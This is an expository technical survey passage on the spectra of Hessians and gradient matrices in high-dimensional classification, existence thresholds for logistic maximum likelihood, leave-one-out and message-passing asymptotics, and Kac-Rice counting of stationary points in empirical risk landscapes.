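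The gradient matrix has different outlier thresholds from the Hessian. With $k=3$, samples of class $c$ have weight $4/9$ in block $c$ and all other samples have weight $1/9$. The average weight is $2/9$, as in the Hessian, but class $c$ has two thirds of the total weight with one third of the samples. Its mean therefore produces an outlier at a smaller $\tau$ than in the Hessian, and the other two means do so at a much larger $\tau$. At $\alpha=4$, the outlier equation gives thresholds of $\tau=0.89$ for the class's own mean and $\tau=5.8$ for the other two. For $\tau$ between 1.5 and 5.8, each Hessian block has an outlier for every class, while each block of the gradient matrix has one only for its own class. With two classes, both matrices have the same weights, so their thresholds no longer differ.

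| Inverse variance $\tau$ | Hessian: upper edge | Hessian: outliers | Gradient matrix: upper edge | Gradient matrix: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | none | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.255 (three times) | 0.300 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.088 (three times) | 0.030 | 0.165 and 0.051 (twice) |

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated the gradient matrix at these three values of $\tau$ with $d=20{,}000$ and $n=80{,}000$. The simulations confirmed the order of the transitions, first one outlier and then three. At $\tau=1$ the predicted outlier is only 0.3% above the edge, too close to pick out in a histogram.

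### Outliers from a random start

Many practitioners initialize parameters at random instead of at zero. If the $\theta_c$ are independent Gaussian vectors of length about 1, they are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the means, so they contain no information about the classes. The curvature weights are still correlated with the projections onto the $\theta_c$, which gives the matrix $F$ unusual entries along the initial parameters. The eigenvectors of the resulting outliers can point along these initial parameters and be orthogonal to every class mean. With $k$ classes, there can be up to $2k$ outliers.

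In a two-class example, this can be the only kind of outlier. Let $\tau=1/2$ and $\alpha=10$. The model's predictions depend on $x\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which has variance 4, so the weights have the same distribution as in logistic regression with $\|\theta\|=2$ and standard Gaussian features. Liao and Mahoney found one eigenvalue below the bulk in that case at ten samples per dimension. The difference between the class means produces an outlier only if the inverse variance is at least $2/\sqrt{10}=0.63$, so it produces none here.

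That bound holds because a random start never lowers the threshold for differences between class means. The outlier equation for these differences is $1+zm=-k/\tau$ for any distribution of weights that depends only on the random parameters. With $Y=-D\delta/(1+D\delta)$, the bulk equation gives $1+zm=-\alpha\,\mathbb E[Y]$. At the upper edge $\mathbb E[Y^2]=1/\alpha$, so $\alpha\,\mathbb E[Y]$ is at most $\sqrt\alpha$, with equality only when all the weights are equal. Unequal weights therefore raise the threshold and make the class structure harder to detect.

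### The spectrum during one pass of training

In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a new sample:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \eta=\frac cn ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on sample $i$ and $c$ is a constant. As functions of the training time $t$, the number of steps times $\eta$, the summary statistics in $Q$ follow the closed system of differential equations mentioned earlier. Inserting $Q_t$ into the bulk and outlier equations gives the spectrum at every moment of training.

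Starting from $\theta=0$, the average gradient moves $\theta_c$ in the direction $\mu_c-\bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the cluster means. For small $c$, the Hessian weights in block $c$ then change at the rate

$$\frac{dD_i}{dt}=\frac{k-2}{k^3}\,(\mu_c-\bar\mu)\cdot x_i .$$

These changes average to zero over the data. Because all weights start equal, small changes affect the bulk equation to first order only through their average, so the bulk does not move at first.

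The outliers move during training. Samples with a large projection onto $\mu_c$ gain weight, which increases the curvature along $\mu_c$, while samples from the other classes tend to lose weight. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the outlier of multiplicity $k$ splits into one that grows, with an eigenvector that turns towards $\mu_c$, and $k-1$ that shrink. For $k=3$, $\alpha=4$ and $\tau=3$, differentiating the outlier equation gives initial rates of $+7\%$, $-2\%$ and $-5\%$ per unit of training time. With two classes, the factor $k-2$ is zero and the outlier does not split to first order, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is at its maximum when $\pi=1/2$ and small changes in the prediction barely change the weight.

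Training can also create an outlier. If $\tau$ is slightly below $k/\sqrt\alpha$, the Hessian has no outliers at $\theta=0$, but after a small fraction of $n$ steps an outlier emerges from the bulk, with an eigenvector correlated with $\mu_c$. This is a BBP transition that occurs during training while the noise level stays fixed.

Far from the start, exact thresholds are hard to compute, but data with low enough noise always produce outliers. For any fixed $Q$, the width of the bulk shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$ as the noise decreases, while the outliers approach $p_bD_b$, where $D_b$ is the weight of a noiseless sample at $\mu_b$. An outlier may still appear, disappear and reappear as $\tau$ grows, because the noise also changes the distribution of the weights.

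Ben Arous and colleagues simulated the path with $d=20{,}000$, $k=3$ and $\alpha=4$. They computed the Hessian on test data after 0, 16,000 and 48,000 steps and saw the triple outlier split as predicted. They also tracked the first-layer Hessian of a two-layer network on the XOR problem. In this problem, one class has clusters at $\pm\mu$ and the other at $\pm\nu$, so no linear classifier works.

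*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, proved that the training path aligns with the space spanned by the outlier eigenvectors, provided the noise is small enough and $\alpha$ large enough. The path still aligns with the outlier eigenvectors when training converges to a poor classifier, but there are then fewer outliers than hidden classes. In the XOR problem with little noise, the number of outliers after an initial period of training distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.

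### Fresh data and training data

All the theorems about the training path concern matrices built from data the algorithm has not seen. If the matrix is built from the training samples instead, the parameter is not independent of them, even though the algorithm used each sample only once.

By a rough estimate, the effect need not vanish in the proportional limit. The step on sample $i$ moves $\theta_c$ by $\eta\,\ell'_i x_i$, where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss in $x_i\cdot\theta_c$, so it changes the model's output on that sample by $\eta\,\ell'_i\|x_i\|^2$. Since $\|x_i\|^2$ is about $d/\tau$, the change is about $c\,\ell'_i/(\alpha\tau)$, which does not shrink as $d$ grows. But it is small in typical settings. With $c=1$, $\alpha=4$, $\tau=3$ and $k=3$, the first step changes the output by at most 0.06.

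In the simulations, the Hessian and the gradient matrix each looked much the same whether built from training data or test data, with the same split of the outliers. Ben Arous and colleagues observed this agreement numerically and left its proof open. For full-batch gradient descent, which reuses every sample at every step, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proves where the outliers of the training Hessian lie after a fixed number of steps.

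## What changes when the parameter was fitted to the same data?

The formulas for the Hessian at a fixed parameter $\theta$ assume that $x_i\cdot\theta$ is Gaussian, as it would be for a new sample. This fails at a trained parameter because training has moved $\theta$ to reduce the loss on sample $i$, so the fitted prediction is closer to the label than a prediction for a new sample would be. With a fixed number of samples per dimension, this effect does not vanish as $n$ grows. It changes the distribution of the curvature weights $\ell''(x_i\cdot\hat\theta, y_i)$ at the minimizer $\hat\theta$, and therefore that of the Hessian. For convex losses, the difference has an exact formula.

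### Leaving one sample out

Let $\hat\theta_{-i}$ be the minimizer of the empirical risk without sample $i$. Write $u_i = x_i\cdot\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the left-out prediction and $h_i = x_i\cdot\hat\theta$ for the fitted one. The full gradient vanishes at $\hat\theta$, and the gradient without sample $i$ vanishes at $\hat\theta_{-i}$. Subtracting these two conditions and linearizing gives

$$H_{-i}\,(\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}) \approx -\frac1n\,\ell'(h_i,y_i)\,x_i ,$$

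where $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian without sample $i$. The linearization is accurate because removing one sample changes each of the other predictions by only about $1/\sqrt n$. Multiplying by $x_i^\top H_{-i}^{-1}$ gives

$$h_i = u_i - g\,\ell'(h_i,y_i),\qquad g=\frac1n x_i^\top H_{-i}^{-1}x_i\approx\frac1n\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma H^{-1}\right).$$

As before, the quadratic form is close to the same number $g$ for every sample. Here $g$ is the value at $z=0$ of $\delta$ from the coupled equations for the Hessian.

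The fitted prediction appears on both sides of this equation, which is the stationarity condition of a one-dimensional problem:

$$h_i=\operatorname{prox}(u_i)=\arg\min_h\left\{\frac{(h-u_i)^2}{2g}+\ell(h,y_i)\right\}.$$

This function of $u_i$ is the proximal map of the loss with step $g$. It balances staying near the left-out prediction against lowering the loss on the sample, and a larger $g$ puts more weight on lowering the loss. The left-out prediction is the projection of the sample onto a parameter fitted without it, so the proximal map accounts for all the dependence between the fitted parameter and the sample.

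For least squares the Hessian is the sample covariance matrix, and $g = 1/(\alpha-1)$ for any invertible $\Sigma$. The proximal map then multiplies the left-out residual $y_i-u_i$ by $1/(1+g) = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$ every training residual is half the left-out one. If the label noise has variance 1, the left-out residuals have variance 2, with 1 from the noise in the left-out label and 1 from the error in the parameter. The training residuals have variance 0.5, so the training error is a quarter of the error on new data.

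### Three equations for a convex loss

For a general loss, $g$ depends on the fitted predictions, which in turn depend on $g$. To close the loop, take labels from a single-index model and let $s = x\cdot\theta^*$. The left-out prediction is Gaussian given the fit, and we can split it into a part explained by $s$ and an independent remainder:

$$u = b\,s+\tau Z,\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $b$ is the factor by which the fit scales the true parameter, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the error. Writing $\ell'$ and $D$ for the first and second derivatives of the loss at $h=\operatorname{prox}(u)$, the unknowns $b$, $\tau$ and $g$ solve

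$$\mathbb E[\ell'\,s]=0,\qquad \mathbb E\left[\frac{gD}{1+gD}\right]=\frac1\alpha,\qquad \tau^2=\alpha g^2\,\mathbb E[\ell'^2].$$

The condition $\mathbb E[\ell's]=0$ holds because the gradient at the minimizer has no component along $\theta^*$. The equation for $g$ comes from setting $z=0$ in the pair of coupled equations and evaluating the weights at the fitted predictions.

We can derive the equation for $\tau$ by leaving out a feature instead of a sample. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and we fit the model without a feature $j$ that the labels do not depend on. The slopes of that fit are independent of the feature's values, so the derivative of the risk in the missing coordinate is Gaussian with variance $\mathbb E[\ell'^2]/n$. Once we add the feature, its coefficient becomes minus this derivative divided by an effective curvature $a = \mathbb E[D/(1+gD)]$, which accounts for how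 all the other coefficients readjust. Summing the squares over $d$ coordinates gives $\tau^2=\mathbb E[\ell'^2]/(\alpha a^2)$, and substituting $a=1/(\alpha g)$ gives the third equation. If the risk has no penalty term, correlated features reduce to this case when we substitute $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$ for $\theta$.

Textbook statistics has a formula of the same form, in which the variance of a coefficient is the mean squared slope divided by the squared mean curvature. *Asymptotic normality of robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2021) explains that when $n$ and $d$ are comparable, the slope and its derivative must be composed with the proximal map and evaluated at the noise plus an extra Gaussian term.

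Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, derived the logistic version and compared it with classical theory. When the true log-odds $x\cdot\theta^*$ have variance 5 and there are five samples per dimension, the solution has $b = 1.499$, so the fit overstates every effect by half on average. With the error term included, the fitted log-odds on new samples have a standard deviation of 3.97, against 2.24 for the true ones, so the model is far too confident. A fitted coefficient with no true effect has 1.8 times the classical standard deviation. In simulations with 4,000 samples and 800 features, the standard test rejected a true null hypothesis 10.8% of the time at a nominal 5%.

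With ten samples per dimension, the predicted factor is 1.1678. Sur and Candès measured 1.1681 across 68,000 simulated data sets with 800 features. The prediction also held for features that imitate genetic data, with values 0, 1 and 2.

### When the logistic estimate exists

The three equations sometimes have no solution. If some direction $\theta$ satisfies $y_i\,(x_i\cdot\theta)>0$ for every sample, with labels $y_i=\pm1$, then scaling $\theta$ up drives the logistic loss to zero, so the empirical risk has no minimizer or other stationary point. Sur and Candès found that their system has a unique solution exactly where a minimizer exists.

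For labels assigned by coin flips, the threshold is $\alpha=2$. This result comes from Thomas Cover, who counted how many of the $2^n$ possible labelings of $n$ points in general position a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The fraction that can be separated equals the probability that $n-1$ fair coin tosses give fewer than $d$ heads. For large $n$, this probability is near one if $d>n/2$ and near zero if $d<n/2$.

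Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the threshold to labels that depend on the features, for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance. Let $V=y\,s/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the variance of $s$, and let $Z$ be an independent standard Gaussian. Without an intercept in the true model, the estimate exists with probability tending to one if

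$$\frac1\alpha<\min_t\,\mathbb E\left[(tV-Z)_+^2\right]$$

and fails to exist if the inequality is reversed. The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The proof is geometric. The right-hand side is the squared distance, per sample, from a random Gaussian vector in $\mathbb R^n$ to a cone built from $V$ and the vectors with non-negative entries. A random subspace of $\mathbb R^n$ meets such a cone once its dimension exceeds the expected squared distance, and a meeting point is a separating direction.

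Without a signal the minimum is $\frac12$, which recovers Cover's threshold of two samples per dimension. A stronger signal makes the classes easier to separate, so the estimate needs more data to exist. The threshold is 2.28 samples per dimension when $\gamma^2=1$ and 3.07 when $\gamma^2=5$, and it grows without bound as the signal grows. Unbalanced labels also raise the threshold. If 90% of the labels are positive and the features are irrelevant, it is 3.9 for a model with an intercept. In simulations with 4,000 samples, the estimate existed in every run above 4.2 samples per dimension and in none below 3.6. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar transition for other models with binary labels and for elliptical features, which include Gaussian ones.

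### The Hessian at the minimizer

Removing one sample barely changes the other samples' weights, so the coupled equations for a fixed parameter still give the bulk of the Hessian. The only difference is that each sample's weight is now $D=\ell''(\operatorname{prox}(u),y)$. We first solve for $b$, $\tau$ and $g$, which determines the distribution of the weights, and then solve the coupled equations at every $z$.

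In the earlier example of logistic regression on coin-flip labels with $\alpha=4$, solving the equations numerically gives $g=1.86$ and a minimizer of length 1.60, although the best parameter for new data is zero.

| Logistic regression, random labels, $\alpha=4$ | At $\theta=0$ | At the minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.693 | 0.548 |
| Average loss on new samples | 0.693 | 0.952 |
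| Average curvature weight | 0.25 | 0.186 |
| Bulk of the Hessian | 0.063 to 0.563 | 0.043 to 0.437 |

The model classifies 72% of the training labels correctly, although they are pure noise. The bulk has moved towards zero because the model is confident about many samples, which lowers their weights. If we ignored the dependence on the data and used fresh projections with the same variance, we would get an average weight of 0.171, which is 8% too low. The true average is higher because fitting pulls many confidently wrong left-out predictions back towards zero, where the logistic loss curves most.

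### Several classes at once

Asgari and colleagues prove the general version for $k$ parameter vectors and a loss that is convex in the $k$ predictions, with Lipschitz derivatives up to third order. The features are Gaussian with an invertible covariance, and the labels follow a multi-index model with independent noise. If the risk includes a ridge penalty, the theorems also require uncorrelated features. The step $g$ becomes a $k\times k$ matrix, the error variance $\tau^2$ becomes a $k\times k$ covariance, and the proximal map acts on all $k$ predictions of a sample together.

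They also identify the solutions of these equations with the minimizers of a convex function, whose minimum is the limit of the lowest training risk. In the single-index case without a penalty the function is

$$\mathcal R(b,\tau)=\min_{\mathbb E[v^2]\le\tau^2/\alpha}\;\mathbb E\left[\ell(b\,s+\tau Z+v,\;y)\right].$$

The minimum is over random shifts $v$, which may depend on $s$, $Z$ and $y$. With $v=0$ the expectation is the risk on new data, so $v$ is the shift that fitting adds to each prediction. The constraint caps the mean square of $v$ at $\tau^2/\alpha$. The multiplier for this constraint is $1/(2g)$, and minimizing over $v$ separately for each sample gives the proximal map. In the least-squares example with $\alpha=2$, we have $\tau^2=1$ and the shifts have mean square 0.5, which equals the cap.

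We can use this description to determine when the equations have a unique solution. They always have one with a positive ridge penalty. Without a ridge penalty, a strictly convex loss gives either a unique solution or minimizing sequences that diverge, as in logistic regression on separable data.

Asgari and colleagues show that when the solution is unique, the joint distribution of fitted predictions, hidden projections and noise converges to the predicted one. The Hessian's spectrum also converges to its prediction, after a change of coordinates that makes the features uncorrelated. The result still requires that, at the minimizer, the curvature along the fitted and hidden directions is not exponentially small and the slopes of the loss do not degenerate in any direction. The proof bounds the expected number of stationary points with atypical statistics, so deviations from the predictions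 have exponentially small probability.

The main application is multinomial regression, which is logistic regression with $k+1$ classes. Earlier proofs for several classes assumed a uniform positive lower bound on the Hessian, which the multinomial loss does not satisfy without a penalty. For $\alpha>1$ and linearly independent hidden directions, Asgari and colleagues prove that if the equations have a solution, the estimate exists and stays bounded with probability tending to one, and the predictions for its error and its Hessian hold. If the equations have no solution, the probability that the estimate exists within any fixed radius tends to zero.

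The simulations used three symmetric classes and only 250 dimensions, with results averaged over 100 trials. The predicted training loss, test loss, estimation error and classification error all closely matched the simulated values, with and without a ridge penalty. Without a penalty, multinomial regression was far from optimal even at ten samples per dimension.

The Hessian spectra at 3, 5, 10 and 20 samples per dimension also agreed with the theory. With unlimited data, all but at most four of the 500 eigenvalues would have one of two values, one for each parameter vector. In the simulations, two bumps began to form between 5 and 10 samples per dimension, but the eigenvalues were still widely spread at 20. The theory also matched experiments with five classes, including a case where the classes formed three clusters.

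Asgari and colleagues also tested the formulas on the Fashion-MNIST data set, where the Gaussian assumption fails. They passed the 18,000 training images of pullovers, coats and shirts through one network layer with random weights, which gave 250 to 500 features. They rescaled the features to have identity covariance and fitted the model to random subsets of the images. The theory requires the inner products between the true parameter vectors, which are unknown for real images, so the researchers used the inner products from a fit to all 18,000 images.

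The predictions were reasonably accurate, but the errors were systematic. The training loss was lower than predicted and the test loss higher, so the model overfitted more than it would on Gaussian data. But the classification error was also lower than predicted, which suggests that the image classes are better separated than Gaussian ones. The Hessian's eigenvalues were somewhat smaller than predicted. Because the reference parameters came from the same images, these results test the Gaussian formula when its inputs are already known, and do not show that one could predict the error from a small sample alone.

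### How far the proofs reach beyond convex losses

The most direct proof leaves one sample out. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, made it rigorous for linear regression with a general convex loss and features whose entries are independent but not necessarily Gaussian. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the distance from any $\theta$ to the minimizer is at most the gradient norm at $\theta$ divided by $\lambda$. He therefore constructs a candidate for $\hat\theta$ from the leave-one-out fit $\hat\theta_{-i}$ and shows that it is close to $\hat\theta$ by checking that its gradient is small. Removing the penalty requires further assumptions on the loss. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) studies the effect of removing a sample in its own right, and derives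 the limiting distribution of single samples' influence on a convex fit.

For a non-convex loss, the argument fails at its first step, because a small gradient no longer identifies a particular minimizer and removing one sample could move the fit to a different minimum far from $\hat\theta$.

Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm that converges to the minimizer and can be analyzed in its place. Each iteration applies the proximal map to the current predictions, updates the parameter, and includes a correction, the Onsager term, which cancels the dependence that earlier iterations created between the parameter and the data. At a fixed point, the corrected predictions equal the left-out predictions $u_i = h_i+g\,\ell'(h_i,y_i)$. With the correction, the iterates behave like the signal plus Gaussian noise, and a few scalar recursions, called state evolution, describe them exactly.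 Sur and Candès combined this approach with leaving out samples and features.

State evolution describes the algorithm after any fixed number of iterations, so the proof must also show that it gets close to the minimizer in a bounded number of iterations. This step usually relies on convexity. For non-convex losses, the algorithm can still reach some local minima, but the analysis does not cover the others.

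Gaussian comparison inequalities do not require analyzing an algorithm. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016), the standard reference for this approach, rewrites the minimization over $\theta$ as a min-max problem in which the data matrix appears only in a product $v^\top X\theta$. Gordon's inequality compares this with a much simpler problem in which two independent Gaussian vectors replace the matrix. The simpler problem bounds the minimum risk from below. A matching upper bound requires exchanging the minimum and the maximum, which needs convexity, so for a non-convex loss this method gives only the lower bound.

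In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025), Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues take the lower bound from the comparison inequality and build a message-passing algorithm whose risk attains it. This determines the global minimum of some non-convex risks with uncorrelated Gaussian features, under two conditions. One is that the proximal map must be Lipschitz, so it cannot jump. For the normalised phase retrieval loss, whose curvature never falls below $-4$, a step $g$ below $\frac14$ satisfies this condition.

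The other is a stability condition that physicists call the replicon condition. Without a regularizer, and in the notation used here, it reads

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{gD}{1+gD}\right)^2\right]<\frac1\alpha .$$

This is the edge condition for the bulk with the equality replaced by an inequality, and it means that zero lies strictly below the bulk of the Hessian at the minimizer. A convex loss satisfies it automatically, because $gD/(1+gD)$ lies between 0 and 1 and averages to $1/\alpha$. A non-convex loss can violate it, and then the scalar equations are known to give the wrong answer. Vilucchio and colleagues treat the condition as fundamental for that reason. In one application, regression with outliers in the labels, they show that the non-convex Tukey loss improves on the convex Huber loss.

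The restriction on jumps, by contrast, is partly technical. The objective inside the proximal map has second derivative $1/g+\ell''$. If $\ell''$ falls below $-1/g$ somewhere, the objective can have two local minima, and the proximal map jumps when a change in $u$ switches which one is lower. For the Cauchy loss $\frac12\log(1+r^2)$ of a residual $r$, $\ell''$ reaches $-\frac18$, so jumps appear once $g$ exceeds 8. The usual Onsager term averages the derivative of the proximal map, which leaves out the contribution of the jumps.

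Liu, Adhikari and Pandit (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators*, add the contribution of the map's jumps, which they estimate from the density of the algorithm's inputs at those jumps. They prove that state evolution holds for the corrected algorithm. Their theorem allows feature matrices with any singular values, as long as the singular vectors point in random directions. The algorithm's fixed points are stationary points of the risk, but the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm converges to one, or that the one it finds is the best.

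There are also Hessian calculations without these restrictions. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) computes the spectrum at typical minimizers of a non-convex two-layer network whose hidden units each receive their own block of inputs. As in the convex case, the minimizer's summary statistics determine the bulk. The paper compares this bulk with Hessians from gradient descent runs at finite size, leaving out the outliers that appear in some regimes.

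Gradient descent need not find a typical minimizer, and a non-convex risk can have exponentially many minimizers. Bounding where all of them can lie requires counting the stationary points.

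## How can the stationary points of a random loss be counted?

Mark Kac and Stephen Rice developed a formula in the 1940s for the expected number of zeros of a random function. A stationary point is a zero of the gradient, so the formula also gives the expected number of stationary points. At each $\theta$, it depends only on the probability density of the gradient at zero and the distribution of the Hessian given that the gradient is zero.

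We start with a random function $f$ of one variable. Near a stationary point $\theta_0$, the derivative is approximately $f''(\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0)$, so $|f'|$ is below a small number $\varepsilon$ on an interval of length $2\varepsilon/|f''(\theta_0)|$. If we integrate $|f''|/(2\varepsilon)$ over the set where $|f'|<\varepsilon$, each stationary point therefore contributes 1. Averaging over the randomness and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the Kac-Rice formula for the expected number $N$ of stationary points:

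$$\mathbb E[N]=\int p_\theta(0)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|f''(\theta)|\;\big|\;f'(\theta)=0\,\big]\,d\theta ,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability density of $f'(\theta)$.

For example, the function $f(\theta)=\frac a2\theta^2-b\theta$, with $a>0$ fixed and $b$ standard Gaussian, always has exactly one stationary point, at $b/a$. Its derivative at $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $a\theta$ and variance 1, and $f''=a$. The formula gives

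$$\int \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-a^2\theta^2/2}\,a\,d\theta = 1 .$$

The function $f(\theta)=\frac14\theta^4-\frac32\theta^2-b\theta$, with $b$ standard normal, has three stationary points if $|b|<2$, which has probability 0.954, and one otherwise, so the expected number is 2.91. The Kac–Rice integral gives the same value. If we restrict it to points with $f''\ge0$, it counts only the minima, of which there are 1.95 on average. If we drop the absolute value around $f''$, each maximum counts as $-1$ and the integral equals 1 for any distribution of $b$ with a density.

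In $d$ dimensions, the determinant of the Hessian replaces $f''$, because it measures how much the gradient map stretches volume:

$$\mathbb E[N]=\int p_\theta(0)\;\mathbb E\Big[\,\big|\det\nabla^2\hat R(\theta)\big|\;\Big|\;\nabla\hat R(\theta)=0\Big]\,d\theta .$$

The formula holds if the gradient has a continuous density near zero and, with probability one, no stationary point has a singular Hessian. The expected number of stationary points, $\mathbb E[N]$, can grow or shrink exponentially with the dimension $d$, so researchers study the annealed complexity, the limit of $\frac1d\log\mathbb E[N]$.

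### Gaussian landscapes

Physicists first used this method on spin glasses, models of disordered magnets whose energy is a random function of many variables. In the standard models, the energy and its derivatives are Gaussian. If the model also has rotational symmetry, the gradient at a point is independent of the Hessian, and the Hessian is a symmetric Gaussian matrix plus a random multiple of the identity. The semicircle law then gives the Hessian's determinant.

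In 2004, Yan Fyodorov counted the stationary points of a Gaussian random function plus a quadratic bowl of curvature $\mu$. The complexity is zero above a critical curvature $\mu_c$ and $\frac12(r^2-1)-\log r$ below it, where $r=\mu/\mu_c$. At half the critical curvature this is 0.32, which gives about $e^{32}$ stationary points in 100 dimensions. The disappearance of all stationary points except the intended one is now called trivialization. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý later counted the stationary points of spherical spin glasses by energy and by index, the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian.

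An empirical risk is not Gaussian, even if the features are, because the loss is a non-linear function of the projections. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019) extended the method to such risks in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*. For a general loss, they condition on the projections, which makes the gradient Gaussian. (Tsironis and Moustakas later used the same main title for a paper on correlated features.)

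### The calculation for an empirical risk

Let the features be independent standard Gaussians and let $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ have length 1, with overlap $q=\theta\cdot\theta^*$. Write $h_i=x_i\cdot\theta$ and $s_i=x_i\cdot\theta^*$ for the two projections of sample $i$, and $\ell(h,s)$ for the loss, with derivatives $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ in $h$. On the sphere, only directions orthogonal to $\theta$ matter. If $P$ is the projection onto these directions, the gradient and Hessian are

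$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell'_i\,Px_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_i\ell''_i\,(Px_i)(Px_i)^\top - r\,P,\qquad r=\frac1n\sum_i h_i\ell'_i .$$

The shift $r$ is the slope of the risk in the radial direction. It appears because a path along the sphere bends inwards, so a risk that increases outwards has smaller curvature along the sphere.

The pairs $(h_i,s_i)$ are independent draws from $\mu_q$, the Gaussian distribution with unit variances and correlation $q$. Let $\nu$ be their empirical law, which puts weight $1/n$ on each pair. The risk, the shift $r$ and the distribution of the curvature weights are all averages over $\nu$. As before, the component of each sample orthogonal to $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is independent of $\nu$.

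**The density of the gradient.** Given the projections, the $d-2$ coordinates of the gradient orthogonal to both vectors are independent Gaussians with variance $A/n$, where $A=\int\ell'^2d\nu$ is the mean squared slope. Their density at zero is $(n/2\pi A)^{(d-2)/2}$. The area of the sphere is about $(2\pi e/d)^{d/2}$, so the product of the two is about $(e\alpha/A)^{d/2}$. Halving all the slopes therefore multiplies the density by about $2^d$. The share of the sphere with overlap near $q$ contributes a factor $(1-q^2)^{d/2}$. The last coordinate of the gradient, towards $\theta^*$, depends only on the projections, so setting it to zero restricts the possible laws to those with $\int(s-qh)\,\ell'\,d\nu=0$.

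**The Hessian at a stationary point.** Let $Z$ be the $(d-2)\times n$ matrix of the remainders of the samples. The gradient vanishes if each row of $Z$ is orthogonal to the vector of slopes $(\ell'_1,\dots,\ell'_n)$. Conditioning on this removes each row's component along that vector, which changes $ZDZ^\top$ by a matrix of rank at most two. The row and column for the direction towards $\theta^*$ also contribute only a low-rank term. The Hessian therefore has the same bulk as a weighted matrix with fixed weights, shifted by $-r$.

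**The determinant.** The logarithm of the determinant, divided by $d$, is the average of $\log|\lambda|$ over the eigenvalues. In the limit this becomes

$$\kappa(\nu)=\int\log|\lambda-r|\;\rho_\nu(\lambda)\,d\lambda ,$$

where $\rho_\nu$ is the limiting spectrum of $\frac1n X^\top DX$ with weights drawn from $\nu$. We need the logarithm of the expected determinant and not the expected logarithm, but the two agree to leading order. To change the average by a fixed amount, the whole bulk has to move, which has a probability of about $e^{-cd^2}$ for some constant $c$. The determinant varies only by factors exponential in $d$, too little to make such events matter.

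The Stieltjes transform gives this integral directly. If $m$ solves the scalar equation for the weighted matrix at $z=r$, then

$$\kappa(\nu)=\alpha\int\log\Big|1+\frac{\ell''m}{\alpha}\Big|\,d\nu-\log|m|-r\operatorname{Re}m-1 .$$

**The probability of the projections.** By Sanov's theorem, the probability that $n$ independent draws from $\mu_q$ have an empirical law close to $\nu$ is about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu_q)}$, where the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu_q)$ is the average of $\log(d\nu/d\mu_q)$ under $\nu$. For example, the relative entropy of 60% heads with respect to a fair coin is 0.020, so the probability of getting 60% heads in 1,000 fair flips is roughly $e^{-20}$.

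The expected number of stationary points sums over all laws $\nu$, and the largest exponent dominates the sum. For stationary points with overlap $q$ and risk $e$, the annealed complexity is

$$\mathcal C_{\text{all}}(q,e)=\frac{1+\log\alpha}{2}+\frac{\log(1-q^2)}{2}+\sup_\nu\Big[-\frac12\log\int\ell'^2d\nu+\kappa(\nu)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu_q)\Big].$$

The supremum is over laws with $\int\ell\,d\nu=e$ that satisfy the restriction from the gradient.

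| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $\frac12(1+\log\alpha)$ | Area of the sphere and sample size in the gradient's density |
| $\frac12\log(1-q^2)$ | Share of the sphere with overlap $q$ |
| $-\frac12\log\int\ell'^2d\nu$ | Density of the gradient at zero, higher for small slopes |
| $\kappa(\nu)$ | Determinant of the Hessian |
| $-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu_q)$ | Probability that the projections follow the law $\nu$ |

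### Two checks by hand

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli tested the formula on risks whose stationary points are known. The first is the linear risk $\frac1n\sum_i x_i\cdot\theta=\bar x\cdot\theta$, where $\bar x$ is the average sample. It has two stationary points on the sphere, $\pm\bar x/\|\bar x\|$. There is no hidden direction, so the term in $q$ drops out. All slopes are 1 and all curvature weights are 0, so $\kappa=\log|r|$, where $r$ is the mean of $\nu$. The most probable law with mean $r$ is a shifted Gaussian, whose relative entropy is $r^2/2$. The supremum of $\log|r|-\alpha r^2/2$ is at $r=\pm1/\sqrt\alpha$, and the complexity is zero, which agrees with there being two points. The formula also correctly gives the risk at these points as $\pm1/\sqrt\alpha$, since the length of $\bar x$ tends to $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

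The second risk is $\frac12\theta^\top S\theta$, where $S$ is the sample covariance. Its stationary points are the $2d$ unit eigenvectors, counting both signs, and $r$ is the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. At $\alpha=4$ the formula gives a complexity of zero for every $\lambda$ in the bulk, from 0.25 to 2.25, and a negative complexity outside it, such as $-0.50$ at $\lambda=3$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one such point exists is at most the expected number of such points, so in 100 dimensions the sample covariance has an eigenvalue near 3 with a probability of at most about $e^{-50}$.

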